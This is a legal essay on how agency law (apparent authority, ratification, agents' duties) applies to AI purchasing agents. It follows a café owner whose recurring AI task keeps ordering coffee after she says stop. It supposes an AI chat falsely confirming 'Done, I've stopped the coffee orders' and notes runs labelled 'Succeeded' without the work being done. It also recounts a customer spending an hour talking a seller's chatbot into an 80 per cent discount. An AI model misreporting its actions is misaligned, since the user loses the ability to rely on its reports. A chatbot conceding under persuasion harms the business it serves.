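A good employee would also ask whether she meant to stop for good or only until the café reopened. If she meant only until it reopened, the firm could plan to order on the last Monday of the closure. If the firm ignored her call and bought all six deliveries, it would breach its duty under section 8.09 to act only within its authority. She could then try to recover from the firm whatever she had to pay the supplier.

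With the AI task, the supplier heard nothing about her message, and it can argue that orders sent through her tool are her own. So she probably owes the $4,800, and there is no buying firm to claim it from. She might have a complaint against the provider, subject to its terms of service. How strong it is could depend on the reply she got in the chat. If the reply was "Done, I've stopped the coffee orders", she had a reason not to check. If it said that scheduled tasks couldn't be changed from the chat, she had six days to find the page where she could change them.

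She could also have emailed the supplier that Tuesday to say the café was closed and that it should ignore any automated order until she wrote again. If the supplier had read her email, it would have had good reason to query the next order the task sent.

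## When can a third party hold the user to a run that had no authority?

The café owner told a chat to stop her orders, but the coffee supplier never saw that message. The supplier received six more orders, one each Monday, from an account that had bought the same coffee since January. If a human buyer had sent them after reading her message, the supplier would have had to rely on apparent authority, which depends on what the supplier reasonably believed.

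### What the supplier has to show

Under section 3.03 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, the supplier's belief must trace to the café owner's own manifestation, as the sofa customer's belief traced to the manager's badge and desk.

Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) illustrates its limits with a petrol station. Richard, the owner, tells a customer that his attendant can help with anything she needs. She still probably can't hold Richard to a sale of the whole station, because no reasonable customer would think a shop attendant could make it. Jake, who bought the station's uniform online but doesn't work there, can't bind Richard to anything. Customers may reasonably take Jake for staff, but Richard did nothing to make them think so.

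Unlike the Restatement's definition, the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Apparent Agency* (2025), also requires the third party to have relied on the appearance of authority and lost something by it. English law is closer to the instruction. In *Scarf v. Jardine* (1882), quoted in Legal Guide's *Deemed Authority*, Lord Blackburn emphasised people who "acted upon the faith that the authority continued". Reliance is essential if apparent authority is a kind of estoppel, a rule that stops people denying an appearance on which others have relied. But Barnes and Oldham (2021), in *The Legal Foundations of Apparent Authority*, argue from its 18th- and 19th-century history that it grew out of contract law and is a true form of authority.

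The disagreement matters when the owner disowns an order quickly. Suppose the supplier accepts an order at 9:00 and the owner calls to disown it at 9:30, before anyone has packed the coffee. Under the Restatement, she could still be bound. A court that required reliance would probably release her, because the supplier had not yet acted in reliance on the order. Once the van has left, the two approaches usually lead to the same result.

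### A record of paid orders

Under section 3.11, the end of actual authority "does not by itself end" apparent authority, which continues until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority. Similarly, under the Restatement, a principal's death ends the agent's authority as against a supplier only when the supplier has notice of the death.

The closest human precedent for the café's orders is the English case *Summers v. Solomon* (1857). Solomon employed a manager to run his jewellery shop. The manager regularly ordered stock from Summers, and Solomon paid for it. After leaving the job, the manager ordered more jewellery from Summers in Solomon's name and disappeared with it. Solomon had to pay for that too, because his earlier payments had led Summers to believe that the manager could buy for him, and he had not told Summers that the manager had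 left.

Solomon created this authority just by paying Summers regularly, and he could have ended it with a letter. The café owner has paid for about twenty orders and could end the supplier's belief with an email. Her position is weaker than Solomon's in one way, because the coffee arrives at her café, while Solomon never received the goods.

Solomon paid the bills himself, but the café's task places the order and its account pays automatically. So she could argue, as he could not, that the record consists entirely of the software's own acts, which can't create apparent authority. A court would probably still treat the payments as hers, because she opened the account, supplied the card and let it be charged for the coffee every week. The argument would be stronger for a firm whose employee had opened an account in its name without permission and paid with a personal card, because even a long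 record of payments would include none from the firm.

### What else the supplier can see

FBT Gibbons, an American law firm, says online sellers rely on a "stack" of signals, such as a genuine login, a valid card, a purchase history and a platform's statement that the AI agent may act. None of these proves that the user authorised the particular purchase. Sellers' fraud checks mostly look for stolen credentials, so a stale order from a genuine account will pass them.

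Some signals still support a reasonable belief. By leaving her account open, the café owner lets the supplier think she is still a customer. Her stored card suggests she is willing to pay for what the account orders. Both are weak evidence of what she wants to buy. Her purchase history is stronger evidence, but it also limits what the supplier can assume. Twenty orders for 40 kg support another order for 40 kg, but not one for 4,000 kg or an espresso machine.

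A label that identifies the sender as an AI agent is harder to assess. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can show that an AI agent had technical permission to act, but cannot show what legal authority it acted under. The label also usually comes from a provider or a shopping platform. If the owner linked her café account knowing that the provider would present the task as acting for her, the supplier can trace its belief in the task's authority to her. If the provider added the words "authorised buyer" without her knowledge, the supplier may be no more able to rely on them than on Jake's uniform.

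The supplier can also infer from the label that perhaps nobody looked at the order that morning. That hardly matters for the usual 40 kg, because a standing order exists so that nobody has to look, but it gives the supplier another reason to check an unusual order.

### When the supplier should ask

A supplier needn't investigate every routine order, but it should ask about an order when it learns something that doesn't fit, such as a delivery address in another city, a tenfold increase in quantity, or that the order is for a café it knows has closed.

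A British dispute from February 2026 shows how such warnings can accumulate, though the AI there was the seller's. According to Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a customer reportedly spent an hour persuading a small firm's chatbot to create a discount and keep raising it. When the discount reached 80 per cent, the chatbot produced a coupon code. The ordering system rejected it, so the customer paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds and typed the code into the comments. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit.

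Hinojosa argues that apparent authority should generally bind businesses to their chatbots' promises, even where there is a standard disclaimer. That may be right for a customer who asks a simple question and gets a plausible answer. The customer who argued for an hour to get 80 per cent off, and then saw the checkout reject the code, has a much weaker case, because both facts were good reason to ask a person. The story comes from a Reddit post, and Hinojosa doesn't mention a court ruling.

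The supplier also has to ask the right person. If it doubts a human buyer's order, it should ring the café on a number the owner had already given it, not reply to the buyer.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), didn't use apparent authority. It was a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket, but linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked two flights for a total of 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduction within a week, but Air Canada refused it.

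The tribunal calculated that the flights would have cost $979.48 at the bereavement rate and awarded Moffatt the difference, $650.88. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it seemed to treat the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He wrote that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on its answer, and that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another.

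These are findings of negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they rely on. Moffatt had no lawyer and hadn't named a legal theory, so Rivers supplied one. A claim based on apparent authority would have depended on whether Air Canada had led customers to believe that the chatbot could commit the airline to a refund. Moffatt would probably have received the same amount on that claim, because the tribunal used the bereavement fare to measure the loss. But an airline that had tested its chatbot carefully might defeat a negligence claim and still be bound by the chatbot's offer under apparent authority.

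*Moffatt* is therefore little help to the coffee supplier, which wants payment for goods and isn't complaining of bad information. The decision also doesn't bind other courts, because it came from a small-claims tribunal.

### What if the supplier never thought about an agent?

*Moffatt* indirectly supports Mik's doubt that outsiders always see two parties when they deal with a company's software, because the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the website. Summers knew Solomon's manager and had a belief about what the manager was authorized to buy. The coffee supplier, by contrast, sees only an order from the café, so it may have no belief about an agent's authority for a court to assess.

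One answer is that the supplier's belief can be implicit. If a company owns the café, the supplier must assume that somebody there had authority to order, because companies act only through people. This argument is less convincing when the owner runs the café in her own name, because the supplier may assume that she placed the order herself.

Estoppel avoids the problem more directly, because under section 2.05 the supplier needn't have believed anything about an agent's authority. It must have believed that the order was on the café's account and justifiably changed its position as a result, for instance by roasting and delivering the coffee. It must also show that the owner caused the belief intentionally or carelessly, or that she knew of it and didn't take reasonable steps to correct it. The section refers to an "actor" who purports to deal for someone else, so a court would have to accept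 that software can be an actor.

The owner's conduct matters more under estoppel. If she read "Done, I've stopped the coffee orders" in the chat, she wasn't obviously careless about the next order. But when that coffee arrives anyway, she knows the supplier is still filling orders. If she says nothing to the supplier that week, she will have trouble defending herself over the following order.

The rules on undisclosed principals don't quite fit the café's case, because there the principal is visible and only the software is hidden. In *Watteau v. Fenwick* (1892), Humble ran a hotel in Stockton-upon-Tees with his own name over the door. The real owners allowed him to buy only bottled ales and mineral water, but he ordered cigars on credit from a seller who had never heard of them. When the seller found out who the owners were, he sued them for the price and won. Section 2.06 similarly prevents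 a hidden principal from relying on private instructions that cut the agent's authority below what an outsider would reasonably have expected. The section would apply more naturally if the café bought its coffee through a firm that ordered in the firm's own name.

The simplest answer is to treat the order as the owner's own, as Mik herself prefers. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body for international trade law, takes this approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. The accompanying guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited, all of which point to the café owner. She needn't have known about the particular order. Article 7 leaves the law of agency in place, and the Model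 Law has no force until a country enacts it.

Direct attribution is less secure when the instruction is vague. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* quotes L. H. Scholz's view that vague instructions to an algorithm don't show enough intent to support a contractual promise. An owner who wrote "keep us stocked" could use that argument if the run bought an unfamiliar tea. It won't help an owner who named the supplier, quantity and price.

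### When both sides are machines

The supplier may also use software to accept orders. The café's run sends an order at 9:00, the supplier's system confirms it a second later, and no person forms a belief about the order until the warehouse opens.

The leading case on contracts between machines is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). B2C2's software traded cryptocurrencies automatically on Quoine's exchange, basing its prices on other traders' orders. Maxime Boonen, the director who designed the software, added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, for times when there were too few orders to use. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its own trading program, which supplied most of the market's orders, so the orders thinned out. Quoine's system then treated two customers who had borrowed ether as unable to repay, and automatically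 bought ether for them at the best price on offer, which was B2C2's fallback price, about 250 times the market rate.

Quoine reversed the 13 trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won. The majority held that the two programs' trades were contracts even though nobody knew about the trades or their terms in advance. Quoine argued that the contracts rested on a mistake that B2C2 should not be allowed to exploit. To decide what B2C2 knew, the majority looked at what its programmer, Boonen, knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They would also have counted the knowledge of anyone who discovered the problem in that period and let the program run to profit from it. Boonen hadn't foreseen the breakdown and learned of it only after the trades. The majority added that the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the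 trades.

Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what was happening, and he thought the answer was obvious. When Boonen saw the trades the next morning, he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," Mance wrote, and he didn't think traders had agreed to accept whatever a plainly broken system did.

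The case was about mistake, and Mance mentioned apparent authority only in passing. But the two opinions suggest different ways to attribute to the supplier a belief that nobody held at the time. On the majority's approach, a court would look at the supplier's staff, who set up the café's account in January believing that its orders were genuine, and would treat that belief as lasting until one of them learned otherwise. On Mance's approach, the court would ask what a reasonable supplier would have thought on seeing Monday's order alongside the supplier's records on the café.

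Mance's approach suits stale orders better, because otherwise a supplier whose staff never looked at its records would be safer than one whose staff did. The majority's main reply is that people who choose to trade by machine give up a last look at each deal, and a court shouldn't provide one afterwards. That is persuasive for professional currency traders, but less so for a café and a roaster who deal once a week and could easily telephone each other.

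The majority's method also depends on the programs being deterministic, meaning that they always give the same output for the same input. Boonen chose the price of 10 bitcoin himself, so a court could ask him why. If the supplier uses an AI model to decide which orders to accept, perhaps nobody decided in advance how it should respond to an order from a closed café.

UNCITRAL offers countries an optional rule, article 8, under which the other party can't rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. This would deal well with an order for 4,000 kg. A stale order is more difficult, because an owner who set up a weekly purchase could reasonably have expected it to continue, even if she forgot about it. Once she has been told in a chat that the orders have stopped, she has a better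 case that she could not reasonably have expected another one, but she still has to prove that the other party knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it.

The parties can agree on a different rule. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) builds on the Model Law to provide terms for businesses, though the European Law Institute had not approved the May draft. A small café probably needs only one sentence in its account terms, such as a requirement that the supplier confirm by phone after any failed delivery.

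### The six orders after "stop"

The supplier can probably enforce all six orders, worth $4,800, if it knew nothing of the owner's message or any other problem. It would rely on apparent authority if a human buyer placed the orders, while orders placed by the owner's software would count as her own.

The closure doesn't necessarily change this, even if the supplier knew about it. The owner was at the café when the second delivery arrived. If she took the bags from the driver without comment, the supplier had some reason to think she wanted coffee during the building work, perhaps to stock up for the reopening.

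Now suppose nobody is there for the next delivery, the first of the six. The driver brings the coffee back and records that the café is shut. The supplier can still rely on that order, because it reasonably believed the order was authorised when it accepted it. But when the account orders another 40 kg the following Monday, a reasonable supplier would ring the owner. If it ships the remaining five orders without asking, it will struggle to show apparent authority for them, and $4,000 of its claim is in doubt. The tool view should lead to a similar result if the supplier had good reason to realise that she didn't mean to order, but that argument is less certain, because wanting less coffee than she ordered isn't a mistake about the terms of the contract.

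The two approaches differ more if the supplier emails the café to check the order and the run answers "Please deliver as usual." If a human buyer whose authority had ended sent that answer, it would not strengthen the supplier's claim, because agents can't establish their own authority by asserting it. But if the software is the owner's tool, the answer is her own message, and the supplier has the customer's confirmation. She could object that a machine wrote it only if the supplier knew that. An owner who lets a task answer her email may therefore be unable to use the supplier's doubts as a defense.

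If she had emailed the supplier on that first Tuesday to ignore automated orders, and it had read the message, it could no longer have reasonably believed that she wanted the next order. Automatic acceptance wouldn't save its claim, since even the majority in *Quoine* would count what the supplier's staff had learned before the order arrived. Article 8 wouldn't apply easily, because an owner who warns about stray orders clearly expects them. But she wouldn't need it, because the supplier would know that the orders weren't genuine offers to buy.

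Even if the order is enforceable, she may not owe the full $800. If she refuses the bags and the supplier can sell them to another café, the supplier can usually claim only what it lost on the sale.

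## Does keeping the results make the user answerable for the run?

When the café reopens in August, its store room holds all eight deliveries from the closure, 320 kg of coffee in total. The builders took in most of them. Over the next fortnight the owner serves coffee from two deliveries and leaves the other six alone. The recurring task sent a summary of each order to her inbox, and she hasn't opened any.

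A user who never authorised an order can still become liable for it by ratifying it, which means accepting it afterwards. Selling the coffee may be enough, since ratification doesn't require a signature or a call to the supplier.

### What counts as ratification

Sections 4.01 to 4.08 of the Restatement contain the American rules. Kleinberger (2011), in *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs*, gives the example of Toklas, a janitor who agrees to let a flat although she has no power to do so. When the tenant rings about moving in, the building's owner says that Toklas is only the janitor, then adds, "But we'll go ahead." Those words bind both the owner and the tenant to the six-month lease, as if Toklas had had authority when she agreed to it.

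The owner could have ratified the lease without speaking to the tenant. Conduct is enough if the conduct could be justified only by someone who had accepted the act's legal consequences. DeMott notes in *Ratification* that American, English and French law don't require the principal to tell anyone. German law requires the principal to tell either the agent or the third party, and Dutch law requires that the third party be told.

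The principal must have existed when the agent acted and must have legal capacity when ratifying. English law also requires capacity at the time of the act. If an order went out while the café owner was delirious in hospital, she could ratify it under the American rule once she recovered, but probably not under the English one.

DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option. If coffee prices rise in July, the owner can keep the coffee at the old price, and if they fall, she can disown the order. Section 4.05 limits this advantage by treating her ratification as too late if the supplier has already withdrawn, or if circumstances have changed so much that holding the supplier to the deal would be unfair. Kleinberger repeats the standard example, in which someone sells an owner's land and the house on it without authority, and the house burns down the next day. The owner can't then force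 the buyer to take the land by ratifying the sale. English law protects the third party less, because ratification there takes effect from the date of the original act and so defeats a withdrawal made in the meantime.

Under section 4.07, the principal can't accept only the good parts of a single transaction. If someone sells Vladi's car without permission and adds a 90-day warranty, Vladi can't ratify the sale and refuse the warranty.

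Ratification usually releases the agent too, so a principal can't usually keep a good bargain and still hold the agent liable for making it. DeMott points out that many agents who exceed their authority are simply mistaken. A principal who ratifies only to avoid a loss keeps her claims against the agent. Suppose a buying firm had ordered the coffee after the owner told it to stop. If she sold the coffee because she was glad to have it, she would have little left to claim from the firm, but if she sold it only because it would otherwise go stale, she could still claim her loss.

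### Keeping the coffee and saying nothing

Keeping a benefit can amount to ratification if the person knows about the deal that produced it. In another of Kleinberger's examples, Toklas offers Mike a year's tenancy at $50 a month below the usual rent if he mows the grass, and he mows it four times in the first month. A landlord who knew of the offer and accepted the mowing has ratified the whole year's bargain, but one who didn't know owes Mike only the fair value of the work.

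The principal must also have a real choice about the benefit. DeMott discusses *Siener v. Zeff*, in which a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping this money, but the court would not conclude this without examining the facts more closely. By the same reasoning, if an AI provider gave the café owner an $800 credit for a faulty run, taking the credit wouldn't by itself show that she had accepted the supplier's order.

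Silence is harder to interpret, because people stay silent for many reasons. In Kleinberger's example, Toklas tells Felix that he can have a job as resident manager, and Felix plans to leave his current job. The landlord learns of the offer and Felix's plan but says nothing, and Felix resigns. The landlord has ratified the offer, because anyone who objected would have said so. DeMott adds that past dealings can give silence a meaning. The café has paid for about twenty orders without rejecting one, so the supplier will naturally take silence about another as approval, and the owner has reason to know that.

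Harris asks in *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court* how silence can bind someone when contract law normally requires them to show assent. He traces the doctrine through fifteen Supreme Court cases and concludes that ratification belongs to agency law, which often makes principals answer for contracts they didn't personally agree to. This reasoning is more persuasive when the principal chose the agent, as the landlord chose Toklas, than when a stranger used the principal's name.

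Courts vary in how clear the conduct must be. *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, a California model jury instruction published on Justia, quotes a decision that says implied ratification includes conduct "inconsistent with any reasonable intention" except approval. Selling the coffee comes close to that, since a café shouldn't sell coffee it doesn't mean to pay for. Leaving six deliveries in a store room for a fortnight doesn't, because the owner might be waiting for the supplier to collect them or might not have had time to deal with them.

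A principal who rejects an unauthorized purchase can still ratify it by later acting as the buyer. In *Majeed v. Weiss et al*, a case in Ceylon's *New Law Reports*, a principal rejected a purchase that his agent had made without authority. The seller insisted on the contract, and the agent later took delivery of some of the goods and shipped them to the principal. The principal dealt with those goods and accounted to the seller for them at the contract price. The court held that he had ratified the contract.

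### What the owner has to know

Under section 4.06, ratification doesn't bind people who didn't know the material facts and didn't realize they were missing them. People who know they are missing facts and ratify anyway take the risk. If the owner says "I haven't read the invoices, but I'll keep whatever it bought", she can't complain later that one delivery cost $22 a kilo.

Kleinberger explains that the second Restatement mostly did not count facts about whether a deal was a good one as material. Under the third, a fact is material if it was relevant to the principal's consent, which is a vaguer test. Suppose the market price of coffee fell by a third in July and the owner kept a delivery without knowing that. The second Restatement's test would probably still bind her, but under the third's she could argue that she isn't bound.

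The third Restatement also makes knowledge a condition of ratification, so the supplier would have to prove that the user knew enough. Under the second Restatement, a principal who ratified without enough knowledge could avoid the ratification afterwards, but had to prove that ignorance.

Judges Nelson and Bybee (2019) disagreed about how much knowledge is enough in the Ninth Circuit case *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds*. Shyriaa Henderson had stopped repaying a student loan. She said debt collectors rang her every 30 to 40 minutes on a number she had never given for the loan. Federal law forbids such calls if the collectors use an automatic dialler. USA Funds owned the loan, but another company, Navient, had hired the collectors. USA Funds could see Navient's daily, weekly and monthly reports on the collectors, and its own audits had recorded improper collection practices.

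Nelson, writing for the two judges in the majority, thought a jury could find that USA Funds had ratified the calls, either because it knew about them or because it knew enough to investigate and kept taking the money instead. Bybee replied that USA Funds had reported the problems it found and asked Navient to correct them, which he did not see as approval. He thought the majority's approach amounted to strict liability, or liability regardless of fault. The majority reversed a ruling for USA Funds and sent the case back without deciding whether USA Funds had ratified the calls.

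A year earlier, Ikuta (2018) had written a Ninth Circuit opinion more favorable to principals in *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Servs*. AC Referral, acting as an agent of Click Media, sent unlawful text messages to promote payday loans. Click Media didn't know the messages were unlawful. According to Manatt's *No Vicarious Liability Without Ratification, Ninth Circuit Rules*, the court said knowing that an agent is engaged in ordinary marketing is not a "red flag" that calls for an investigation.

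The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, is stricter than *Henderson* because it requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of all relevant events. A jury that followed it literally could rarely find that someone had ratified an act through wilful ignorance. I think *Henderson* states the Restatement's rule more accurately, but Bybee's objection matters for recurring tasks, because users would ratify almost everything their software did if merely having access to reports were enough.

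### Eight unopened summaries

A human buyer can lose authority through notice alone, such as a message they had reason to read, but ratification normally requires the owner to know the facts or know that she is missing them. An unopened summary is therefore weak evidence that she knew. Its subject line may be better evidence. If eight emails headed "Coffee ordered: 40 kg, $800" appeared on her phone, she may have learned what she needed without opening them.

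Leaving the summaries unread can also be evidence that she knowingly took a risk. Suppose she sees the emails, realises that they explain the bags in the store room, and starts selling the coffee without reading them. A court could infer that she chose to accept the orders whatever the details were. The inference would be much weaker if the summaries went to a spam folder or a former manager's account.

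A summary she has read is good evidence only if it contains the facts that matter. Suppose a run bought the $22 blend and its summary read "Ordered the usual coffee." If she believes the summary and keeps the delivery unopened, she hasn't knowingly accepted the blend. If she opens the bags, sees the label and serves the coffee anyway, she can no longer rely much on the summary's mistake.

Run-status labels are worse evidence than summaries, because Anthropic's "Succeeded" label describes only how the session ended, and a run can get it even if Claude didn't do the work. Blocked network requests, missing tools and unfinished tasks appear only in the transcript. The owner could see eight runs marked "Succeeded" and still not know whether any order had gone through. An error wouldn't prove that no order existed either, because a run might send the order before it failed.

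However, ignorance of the summaries gives the owner little protection if the runs of an ordinary stale order followed her instruction exactly. She wrote the instruction in January, so she already knows the supplier, the quantity and the expected price, and she can count the deliveries in her store room. The knowledge requirement protects her more when a run departs from the instruction, for example by choosing a blend or accepting an optional subscription.

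A barista who hasn't heard about the dispute might open a third delivery during a busy morning. Page writes in *Sec 970 Necessity Of Full Knowledge Of Facts* that a principal doesn't ratify an agent's contract merely by handing over goods under it if the principal doesn't know about the contract. Similarly, the barista's mistake shouldn't by itself count as the owner's decision to keep the coffee, though the owner would have to pay for what the café used.

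### Accepting one run and permitting the next

Ratification applies to past acts, but DeMott notes that a principal who knows of an agent's acts and does not object can also expand the agent's authority for later acts.

If the owner knowingly accepts coffee that a human buyer ordered during the first closure, the buyer has some reason to think she would want it during a second. She can prevent that inference by saying she will keep this coffee but wants none during future closures.

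The next run of a recurring task may have no information about what the owner kept or returned, but the supplier will remember. Accepting eight runs could strengthen the supplier's claim on a ninth order, even though the software still has the same January instruction. To prevent this, the owner has to change the prompt and write to the supplier.

### Can anyone ratify the act of a tool?

Under section 4.03, which JD Supra quotes, a person can ratify an act only if the actor "acted or purported to act as an agent" on that person's behalf. In *Kristensen*, four of the five defendants had no agency relationship with AC Referral, and it hadn't claimed to act for them. According to the American Law Institute's account of the case, those four therefore couldn't have ratified its messages, even though the messages promoted the lenders' business.

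In *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds* (2019), debt collectors told borrowers they were calling about USA Funds' loans and negotiated repayments on its behalf. When the Ninth Circuit amended its opinion, the majority stressed that ratification can create an agency relationship even where the actor "is not an agent but pretends to be."

An order sent in the café's name doesn't fit this rule well, because it looks like the café's own order and nobody has purported to act for the café. An AI run that is identified in its messages as the café's purchasing assistant is closer to the debt collectors, but the collectors were companies, which can legally be agents. Section 4.03 uses the broad word "actor", so a court could extend it to software, much as DeMott would extend apparent authority. But section 4.01 describes ratification as accepting an act "done by another", which most naturally means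 another person.

If software is a tool, ratifying its act is probably a category error. The order was the owner's from the beginning, like a letter she typed herself, so there is nothing for her to ratify. This matters in practice when the law doesn't treat the original order as binding, perhaps because the supplier knew that she hadn't meant to send it. The supplier then can't rely on ratification and needs another way to charge her for coffee she has already sold.

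A different problem arises when the agent doesn't disclose the principal. In the House of Lords' *Keighley, Maxsted & Co. and Durant* (1901), Roberts, a corn merchant, had authority to buy wheat jointly for himself and Keighley, Maxsted, up to a certain price. According to Chest of Books' *Story Case*, he bought from Durant at a higher price, in his own name and without mentioning the firm. The firm approved the purchase the next day, but both the firm and Roberts later refused the wheat, and Durant sued. The Lords held that the firm couldn't ratify a contract that Roberts had appeared to make for himself. Lord Shand, quoted in *Keighley, Maxsted and Co v Durant*, objected to relying on "an intention locked up in the mind of the contractor".

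The third Restatement rejects this rule and lets an undisclosed principal ratify. The difference could matter if an employee set up the coffee task on a personal account and the orders never mentioned the café. In England, the café couldn't ratify those orders even if the employee had meant the coffee for it. The owner's task doesn't raise this problem, because its orders name the café.

Contract law offers other ways to make her pay. If the original order had no effect, a court could treat the delivery as an offer to sell and her use of the coffee as an acceptance by conduct. That contract would need no agent and would start on the date she used the coffee. She could also make a new agreement with the supplier, which Kleinberger calls a novation. For example, she might agree to pay for two deliveries and return six.

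Adoption is less suitable. Kleinberger describes it as taking up a contract that a purported agent made for someone who can't ratify, often a company that didn't yet exist. Unlike ratification, it takes effect only from the date of adoption. It also requires a purported agent, so it doesn't avoid the original problem.

If there is no contract, the fallback is restitution, which makes her pay the value of the benefit she kept. That value may differ from the price. If similar coffee now costs $17 a kilo, the 80 kg she sold might be worth $1,360 instead of $1,600. The difference may disappear in practice. Kleinberger notes that courts often use the contract price to measure the benefit when the other side has performed in full.

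### Two deliveries sold, six in the store room

Suppose a human buyer had placed all eight orders after the owner told both the buyer and the supplier to stop. The buyer would have had no actual or apparent authority, so the supplier's claim would depend on what the owner did when the café reopened.

If each order was a separate transaction, she has ratified the two whose coffee she knowingly sold, and she owes $1,600 for them. The roasting dates on the bags may show which orders those were. She can refuse the other six, worth $4,800, but she should tell the supplier soon. After a few weeks, a supplier used to dealing with her could reasonably take her silence as a decision to keep the coffee.

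If the café's card paid for all eight orders automatically, the payments don't show that she approved the orders, because she made no decision about them after they were placed. If she sees the charges on her statement and doesn't object, that is better evidence of approval.

The result changes if the eight orders were parts of one transaction. Suppose the buyer had agreed to take 320 kg over eight weeks in return for a discount. The owner can't ratify only a quarter of that bargain, so by selling 80 kg without qualification, she probably ratifies all of it and owes the full price.

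Suppose instead that before selling any coffee she told the supplier she would keep two deliveries only if it took back the other six. Under Kleinberger's account, that isn't ratification, because she has agreed to be bound only on different terms. If the supplier agrees, they have a new contract for two deliveries. If it refuses and she sells the coffee anyway, she risks the result in *Majeed*.

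The café's actual task sends an order each Monday, and the supplier accepts and charges for each one separately, which strongly suggests eight transactions. The same prompt produced all eight orders, which shows that the owner once wanted regular deliveries, but that doesn't by itself turn her weekly purchases into one contract with the supplier.

Now suppose software placed the orders, but the supplier had read her message telling the supplier to ignore them. The orders probably had no effect when the software sent them, and a court might refuse to find that she ratified a tool's act. It could still find that she accepted two deliveries by selling them, and order her to pay $1,600. The other six deliveries would still belong to the supplier, and she could ask it to collect them. If she opens a third delivery before writing to the supplier, she will probably owe for that one as well.

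## What is lost when the agent owes no duties and cannot pay?

If the café owner has to pay the supplier $4,800 for the orders that went out after she typed "stop", she can't recover the money from the software, because it owns nothing and owes her no duties. She might have been able to recover it from a buying firm.

An example from Higgins shows why the claim against the agent matters. A collector asks a friend to bid for an antique table and tells the auctioneer about the arrangement. He then finds a similar table elsewhere and writes to the friend to call off the bid, but doesn't tell the auctioneer. The friend bids anyway and gets the table for £40. The collector has to pay the auctioneer, but the friend has to compensate the collector for his loss, less any benefit the collector got from the purchase. If the auctioneer had never heard from the collector, the friend would have had no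 power to bind the collector, and the auctioneer could have claimed from the friend. In both cases the person who acted without authority bears the loss, whereas the user usually bears it when the buyer is software.

### What a human buyer owes the owner

The sections after 8.01 in the American Law Institute's Restatement set out what an agent's duty of loyalty forbids. The café's buyer can't take a secret commission of $1 a kilo from the roaster, buy the coffee from a roastery the buyer owns, help a rival café, or use the owner's sales figures for someone else's benefit. The owner can consent to any of these, but only if the buyer acts in good faith, deals fairly and tells her the material facts. A general waiver isn't enough, because her consent has to cover a particular transaction or a type of transaction she could expect in the ordinary course.

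An AI agent has no use for a commission, but its provider might collect a fee from every roaster whose coffee the software picks. If the provider were the café owner's legal agent, it would need her informed consent to keep the fee. If it only sells her a tool, it owes her no duty of loyalty, and she has to rely on her contract and consumer law. The same distinction applies to a provider whose software runs both the café's buying and the supplier's selling. A human agent acting for both sides would have to tell both of them.

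Section 8.09 requires an agent to stay within authority and follow instructions, which gives a buyer who might have to pay $4,800 personally a good reason to ring the owner first. It also lets the owner recover the money, though principals do this less often than the rule suggests. DeMott (2003) notes in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* that principals seldom sue their agents, partly because employers worry about morale. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords did hold a lorry driver liable to his employer for the cost of his carelessness. Lord Denning had objected in the court below that no employee would promise never to make a slip. A café owner probably wouldn't sue a barista over 40 kg of coffee, so she gives up much more when AI replaces an insured buying firm than when it replaces a barista.

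The most useful duty for an ageing instruction may be section 8.11, which requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want or that matter to the agent's work. A buyer should tell the owner, without being asked, that the driver found the door locked or that another roaster now charges $17 a kilo. A run will report these things only if someone has designed the task that way, and the owner has no claim against the software if it doesn't.

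Mik argues that an agent must have assets of its own because agents are liable for the losses they cause. That seems too strong as a legal requirement, since many human agents have no money. Section 3.05 lets almost any person act for another, and the actor's own capacity determines what duties and liabilities the actor takes on. So a principal can already have an agent who can bind her but whom nobody can usefully sue. She can avoid that by hiring someone else, but switching to another AI agent would not help, because none on the market has money of its own.

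### The promise to the other side

Human agents also make an implied promise to third parties, called the warranty of authority. Under section 6.10, someone who claims to contract for another person but has no power to bind them must compensate the third party, including for the benefit it expected from the deal. The agent is not liable if they gave notice that they make no such promise, if the third party knew the agent had no authority, or if the supposed principal ratifies the contract.

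English courts took some time to decide whether an innocent agent should pay. *An Unwarranted Approach* (Warents, 2025) recounts *Smout v Ilbery* (1842), in which a man died abroad and his wife, who hadn't yet heard, kept ordering meat on his account. The butcher sued her for the price and lost, apparently because she had acted in good faith and couldn't have known he was dead. Fifteen years later, in *Collen v Wright*, a man who honestly but wrongly believed he could lease out a farm for someone else had to pay damages to the tenant.

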